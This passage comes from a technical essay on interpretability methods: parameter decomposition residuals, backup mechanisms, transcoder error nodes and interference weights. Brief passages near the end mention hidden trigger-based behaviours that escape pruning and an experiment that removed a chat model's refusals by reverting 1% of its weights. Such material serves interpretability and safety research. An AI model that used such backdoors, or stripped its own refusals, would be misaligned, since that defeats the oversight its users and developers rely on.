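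Because an adversary can exploit harmless interference, Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be the wrong requirement. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically perform, and on which inputs. Suppose someone tries to remove some of a model's biology knowledge by turning down components that matter only in biology texts. This edit is unlikely to line up with the random interference on an unrelated input, and if it does, the model's output gets worse only on that input. By contrast, a systematic flaw in the decomposition would change the model's behaviour on many unrelated inputs.

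The test may also be too strict because it masks each rank-one component separately. If two of them form a single mechanism, the adversary can turn one down and leave the other on, whereas a researcher would remove both. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

These arguments only partly excuse the high figures. The evaluation already makes the adversary keep each component's setting the same across all 128 sequences, to stop it from exploiting noise on individual inputs. It still has about 39,000 settings to choose, so it may be fitting the noise in that batch. Applying the same settings to new text would show whether the adversary is exploiting noise or a systematic flaw. Repeating the search with the Delta components held fully on would also help, since the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the ordinary components.

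Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether the current level of robustness is enough for combining explanations, but they think much higher robustness is achievable. They suggest aiming the adversary at groups of components that matter on other inputs in the same batch. A combined explanation would switch on exactly these groups.

### Mechanisms with a backup

Ablation tests can also miss redundant mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms each raise the right token's score by 10 relative to its only rival. The right token's probability is almost 1 with both on, 0.99995 with one on, and 0.5 with neither. As long as one mechanism stays on, masking the other by any amount barely changes the output, so the method can mark the other as unimportant. Leaving it out raises the loss by about 0.00005 nats, whereas a component in the published decomposition has to lower the loss by roughly 0.001 nats to be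 worth including.

Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that parameter decomposition could give incomplete circuits. This matters most to someone who wants to erase a fact from a model, because removing the mechanism listed in the circuit leaves in place any backup mechanism that can still produce the fact. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that circuits in language models contain OR gates, which typically connect several backup paths. In a full decomposition, a backup may still show up as a component that matters on other inputs. In a targeted decomposition, it can be hidden in the Delta component, whose size is not penalized.

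To look for hidden backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey remove a component from the full model and from a bare circuit that contains only the active components. If the full model has a backup outside the circuit, removing the component should do much more harm in the circuit than in the full model. In the example above, removing the listed mechanism leaves a probability of 0.99995 in the full model but only 0.5 in the circuit. Vigouroux and Sharkey flag a component if removing it raises the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

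The check resembles an older criterion called completeness. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains that a circuit is complete if, for every subset of its parts, the circuit and the full model perform similarly when that subset is removed from both.

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried the check on a small transformer trained to copy a number from 1 to 15. They randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so each layer learned the whole task and served as a known backup for the other. The decomposition missed many of the attention mechanisms, and the check detected their equivalents in the Delta components.

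In language models, Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition misses some redundant mechanisms, but no sign of this for the numpy and pandas prompts. The negative result is weak evidence by itself, because the check works only if removing a component from the full model does almost no harm. For the numpy prompt, removal often did more harm in the full model than in the circuit.

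The deletion experiment from the previous section is better evidence. The Delta components stayed on throughout, but the model no longer produced the completion, so they could not produce it without the deleted components.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers have studied residuals longest in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which reproduce activations instead of weights. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. They excluded prompts where the original model was very confident, and on the rest, the model with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

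To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then trace how each active unit influences later units and the output in an attribution graph. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what causes it. They warn that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

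*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt in question, because the errors are specific to each input. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error node supplies the missing 2. On another input, the MLP might output 8 and the transcoder 4, and the same error node would bring the total to only 6. The residual of a weight matrix doesn't have this problem, because it is a matrix whose output changes with the input. The sum stays exact on every input, although the residual may be just as hard to understand.

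According to Shi and colleagues, 39% of the influence from input to output in these graphs passes through at least one error node, with each path weighted by its strength. The share is 63% for per-layer transcoders of the same total size.

A graph can be hard to interpret even when only a small share of influence passes through its error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures this share in graphs built from a model's own neurons. When all the neurons are included, no influence passes through error nodes, but neurons often have mixed meanings. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders left less influence unexplained than the neurons did, but another did not.

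Removing the error nodes shows how much a circuit depends on them. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines how Gemma-2-2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the errors in the vector that carries information between layers eliminated the circuit's performance. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result by Marks and colleagues, who found that removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The removals alone don't establish whether the errors contain features that the autoencoders missed or just keep the reconstructed activations close to ones that later layers can process.

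### Can we predict the leftover?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these errors have structure. They fitted a linear map from the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to the errors of their autoencoders, using 150,000 tokens, and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates. A similar fit explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so the errors are far from random noise.

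The predictable part of the residual shrank as the autoencoders grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller ones had not learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active units also stayed about the same. Both parts raised the model's cross-entropy in proportion to their size.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that the autoencoders leave unexplained:

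0.186 + 2.708 × (number of units)^(−0.317)

By this formula, increasing the number of units from 16,000 to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and adding more units can never lower it below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is an extrapolation. They also note that predicting an error with a linear map doesn't identify any interpretable features in that error.

Training on narrower data can shrink the residual. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical autoencoders had smaller errors, and a linear map predicted less of their remaining error. They seem to have learned patterns that the general-purpose ones missed.

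The linear test would be useless for the Delta component because that component is a matrix, so its output is an exact linear function of its input whether or not it contains anything important. A more informative test would be to decompose the Delta component and see whether a few simple components account for most of its effect.

### What to report about a remainder

Researchers have measured the unexplained part of language models in ways that can't be compared. Shi and colleagues collect three examples:

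| Measure of what remains unexplained | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations in a middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% |
| Influence that passes through error nodes | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about three quarters |

A paper on weight decomposition should therefore report more than one figure. The easiest to report is the size of the remainder, as a share of each original matrix and of that matrix's output on real inputs. We can't tell whether the typical Delta entry of 0.0015 in the published decomposition is small without knowing the typical size of the original weights.

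A small part of a representation can affect a model's output more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, held only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the same part of another concept's representation, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

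Papers should therefore also report what happens when researchers remove the remainder, including under partial and adversarial masks, and how many steps the search for adversarial masks took. They should also report the reverse test, which removes the components and keeps the remainder. If the model can still do the task, the remainder probably contains a backup.

A paper should show which inputs depend on the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey remove single components and report the 99th percentile of the KL divergence over more than 100,000 tokens of general text. Reporting the same figure for the Delta component, and the passages where removing it changes the output most, would help readers tell scattered small errors from a missing behaviour. In a targeted decomposition, this test should use the target data, because the Delta component is supposed to perform most of the computation on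 other data.

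## Should an explanation reproduce every weight?

An explanation of a network's usual behaviour probably doesn't need to reproduce every weight, because the weights contain some interference, which does nothing useful or makes predictions worse. When researchers rewrote a one-layer language model as 331 million connections between more readable units, removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the remaining connections far outnumber the model's original parameters, and a small increase in average loss doesn't show that the removed ones never matter.

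### Where interference weights come from

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the toy model of superposition as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself. The entries of WᵀW are the weights connecting the features. In the pentagon example, five of the 25 weights equal 1 and copy the features. The other 20, which equal 0.31 or −0.81, exist only because five features have to pass through two neurons.

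Deleting those 20 connections makes the toy model more accurate. For example, if the offset is −0.31 and two features 144° apart are both active at strength 1, the full model computes 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 for each, which the ReLU sets to zero. It also outputs 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. With only the five copying connections, the model outputs 0.69 for both active features and zero for the rest.

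The five connections describe well what the circuit is for, but no one could predict from them that the real model loses both features. Olah and colleagues note a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Someone studying such failures would need to keep the interference weights. For alignment, Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that we can ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less, but add that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

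Interference weights are hard to recognise by size: in a more complicated toy model, their sizes overlapped with those of the wanted weights. Comparing two training runs can help. In a simpler toy model, the wanted weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

### A small transformer as 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. Its parts pass information to each other through a vector of 256 numbers.

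They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out the matrices along each path from one readable unit to another. The products are called virtual weights. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are the scores for the next token:

| Connections | Millions |
|---|---|
| Input to output, direct | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, direct | 21.0 |
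| Feature to output | 16.8 |
| Input to output, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to input, setting the attention pattern | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

The model can't adjust all these connections separately. The 21 million direct connections from inputs to outputs, for example, form a matrix of rank at most 256, so changing the connection between one pair of tokens also changes many others. For the same reason, deleting one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any simple edit of the original parameters.

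The virtual weights plus the transcoder's error reproduce the original model exactly. Turner and colleagues don't score that error, so their results leave out whatever it contains.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities. Let a be the list of amounts that the connection adds to each token's score, and p the model's probabilities. Then

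effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

where Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. This comes from the Fisher metric, which measures how far a small change in the scores moves a probability distribution. It approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the connection.

If the connection adds w to a single token's score, its effectiveness on that input is

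½w²p(1 − p)

where p is now that token's probability. With w = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.125 nats. If the token has a probability of only 0.0001, it is 0.00005 nats, because a small boost to a very unlikely token hardly changes the prediction.

Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has a negative value. For the same connection, the increase is

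ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))), plus w if the token is the right one

With w = 1 and p = 0.5, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.62 nats when the token is right and lowers the loss by 0.38 nats when the token is wrong. So the connection reduces the average loss if the token is right more than 38% of the time.

Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a connection helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for every connection on 537 million tokens, but helpfulness only for samples and selected examples.

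### From "IN" to "utions"

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The model's three paths each rank a different token first ("Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path), but all three give "E" a fairly high score.

The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula above, removing this connection can therefore only lower the loss. Turner and colleagues attribute the connection to superposition, since a large value would not help lower the loss if it could be set independently of the other connections.

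The connection does little damage because the other paths keep "utions" improbable. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top connections also lead to plausible upper-case continuations.

A connection's size can still be a good guide to whether it is helpful, but not always. The largest connections from a feature for Chinese text lead to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections are helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest connections lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful.

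Another feature is active on newlines in code. Newline and whitespace tokens affect it most, and the whitespace tokens inhibit it. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these inputs arrive along two paths that nearly cancel. A researcher who looked only for large positive connections would miss the inhibition and could wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

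### How many connections are needed?

Turner and colleagues removed connections from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text:

| Removed | Connections left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest connections first was much worse at every level than using the effectiveness ranking. Even with that ranking, predictions degraded badly when only 1% of the connections were left, which is roughly as many connections as the model has parameters.

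Effectiveness separates helpful connections from harmful ones at the top of the ranking, but not in the middle. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective helpful connection of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

To estimate how many connections a perfect filter would keep, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen connections. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them, which would mean about 158 million helpful connections in the whole model. Random signs would give a similar percentage, since about 13% of the sample had no effect and half of the rest, about 44% of the sample, would be positive. Even so, tens of percent of the sampled connections had helpfulness clearly above zero.

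A less demanding filter would keep only the connections that account for most of the total helpfulness. Keeping 90% of that total takes an estimated 2.43% of the connections, or about 8 million. Keeping 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million, which is more than 15 times the number of original parameters. These estimates add up individual effects, but removing many connections together can have a different effect.

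### A better basis

Helpfulness already measures what such a filter should preserve, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would make this model much sparser. They suggest looking for a better basis, meaning a different set of units to connect.

Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word raises the scores of 1,000 tokens that can begin the next one. Listing this token by token takes a million connections, all of which may be helpful. A single unit for "a word has just ended" needs only 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. This unit is a rank-one component, so weight decomposition is one way to search for a better basis. But it doesn't remove the interference problem. Components in successive matrices also interact through a narrow vector, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them.

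The results also fit a more pessimistic explanation, that transformers aren't very sparse in any basis. A reader suggested this in an online discussion of adversarial parameter decomposition, and guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens and that circuits behind dangerous deception could be active much more often after later training than on ordinary pretraining text. If so, per-input sparsity would be a poor way to isolate these circuits.

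In reply, a defender of the method noted that it had found the two components that direct attention to recent tokens, even though both matter almost everywhere. The defender conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were always active. The reader thought a sparse explanation might still exist, because the world that language models learn about can probably be explained in sparse terms. One small model that looks dense in one basis isn't enough evidence to settle whether such an explanation exists.

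### Interference that helps

Some connections that look like interference improve the model's accuracy. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of the common words in Wikipedia passages. The autoencoders gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

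The simplest case is two features that are always active together and share one dimension. The connections between them can be

[½ ½; ½ ½]

When both features have strength 1, each output gets ½ from its own feature and ½ from the other, so both outputs are correct. A rule that kept only the connection from each feature to its own output would halve the outputs. Helpfulness avoids this mistake because removing a useful connection raises the loss.

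The benefit depends on the data. If only the first feature is active, both outputs are ½, so the same connection causes an error. Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement more often in models trained with weight decay. Turner and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay, so the balance between helpful and harmful connections may differ in models that use it.

### Rare and weak computations

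Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, but a safety researcher may care most about something the model rarely does. Suppose a connection has an effect of 0.125 nats just once in the 537 million tokens. Its effectiveness is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the cut-off for removing 70% of the connections (1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) but below the cut-off for removing 85% (8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰). Removing only 70% can therefore keep strong effects that are extremely rare. But if a connection matters only after a secret trigger phrase that never appears in the sample, its effectiveness is zero and it is among the first removed.

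Weak connections that work together are also easy to underrate, because effectiveness depends on the square of a connection's contribution. In the earlier example, one connection that added 1 to a score had an effectiveness of 0.125. Ten connections that add 0.1 each have the same combined effect, but each has an effectiveness of only 0.00125. The pruning test partly covers this case by removing many connections at once, but it measures only the average loss.

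Changing a small fraction of a model's weights can remove a behaviour that matters for safety without doing much harm elsewhere. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) restored 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that refuses some requests, to their values before chat training. This removed the refusals while maintaining the model's capabilities. An explanation of refusal therefore has to be accurate on requests that the model refuses, however accurate it is on average on other tasks.

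Being hard to explain is not good evidence that a weight is noise. In the sparse models studied in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, only about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats had a robust description. Weights with very small effects were harder to describe reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that these weights may give too little signal, or may have roles that short functions can't express.

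Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a description that omits the circuits they call inactive is only mostly faithful, but they think a shorter description is usually worth the rare failures. This is reasonable if the failures come from random interference, as in their argument about adversarial ablations. It is less convincing if someone trained a hidden behaviour into the model, because that behaviour is designed to trigger rarely.

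### Choosing how much error to accept

If no single level of accuracy suits every purpose, readers could choose how accurate an explanation should be. The essay *Dmitry’s Koan* (2025) argues that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. At the coarse end, statistics about which tokens follow short sequences account for most of a large language model's improvement over random guessing, but nobody would say they explain the model. At the fine end, an explanation has to include every memorised passage. Measuring the loss on held-out text doesn't solve this, because a line from obscure fan fiction can appear in both the training data and the test data.

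The essay proposes picking a loss somewhat higher than the model's own and studying a degraded version of the model at that level. Gradient descent combined with random noise can find nearby weights with the chosen loss. The noise is meant to destroy details that take a lot of information to store but barely improve predictions. However, it could also erase rare behaviours that matter. The essay suggests experiments but reports no results.

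Bushnaq and colleagues propose an adjustable decomposition that would vary the description while leaving the model unchanged. Their importance scores mostly sort components into needed and not needed. They suggest instead training a network to predict a cut-off for each component on each input, based on how much accuracy the reader wants. A reader who accepts a large error would see only the most important components. As the reader asked for more accuracy, the description would include more components until it matched the target model's performance.

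The existing scores allow a limited version of this, because raising the threshold for keeping a component gives a shorter, less accurate description. But Bushnaq and colleagues didn't train the scores for this purpose, and even a threshold of 0 leaves the loss well above the target model's.

Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, already learns a ranking that works at many sizes. At each training step, it picks a random number k of units to keep. Each unit has a learned score s and gets the mask

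1 / (1 + e^(−(s + c)))

where c is chosen so that the masks add up to k. The lower a unit's mask, the more its activation is replaced by the one from a contrasting input. Training then adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. Because k keeps changing, the ranking has to work for both small and large sets, and the top ten units are always among the top hundred. A researcher can therefore lengthen or shorten the explanation without training again.

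This ranking applies to a whole task, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues want a separate description for each input. A single ranking also can't always give the best explanation at every size. In the earlier 2×2 classifier, the best description with three nonzero entries can be a full row of the matrix, while the best with four is the diagonal. The diagonal leaves out one of the row's weights, so going from three entries to four means replacing part of the explanation instead of just adding to it.
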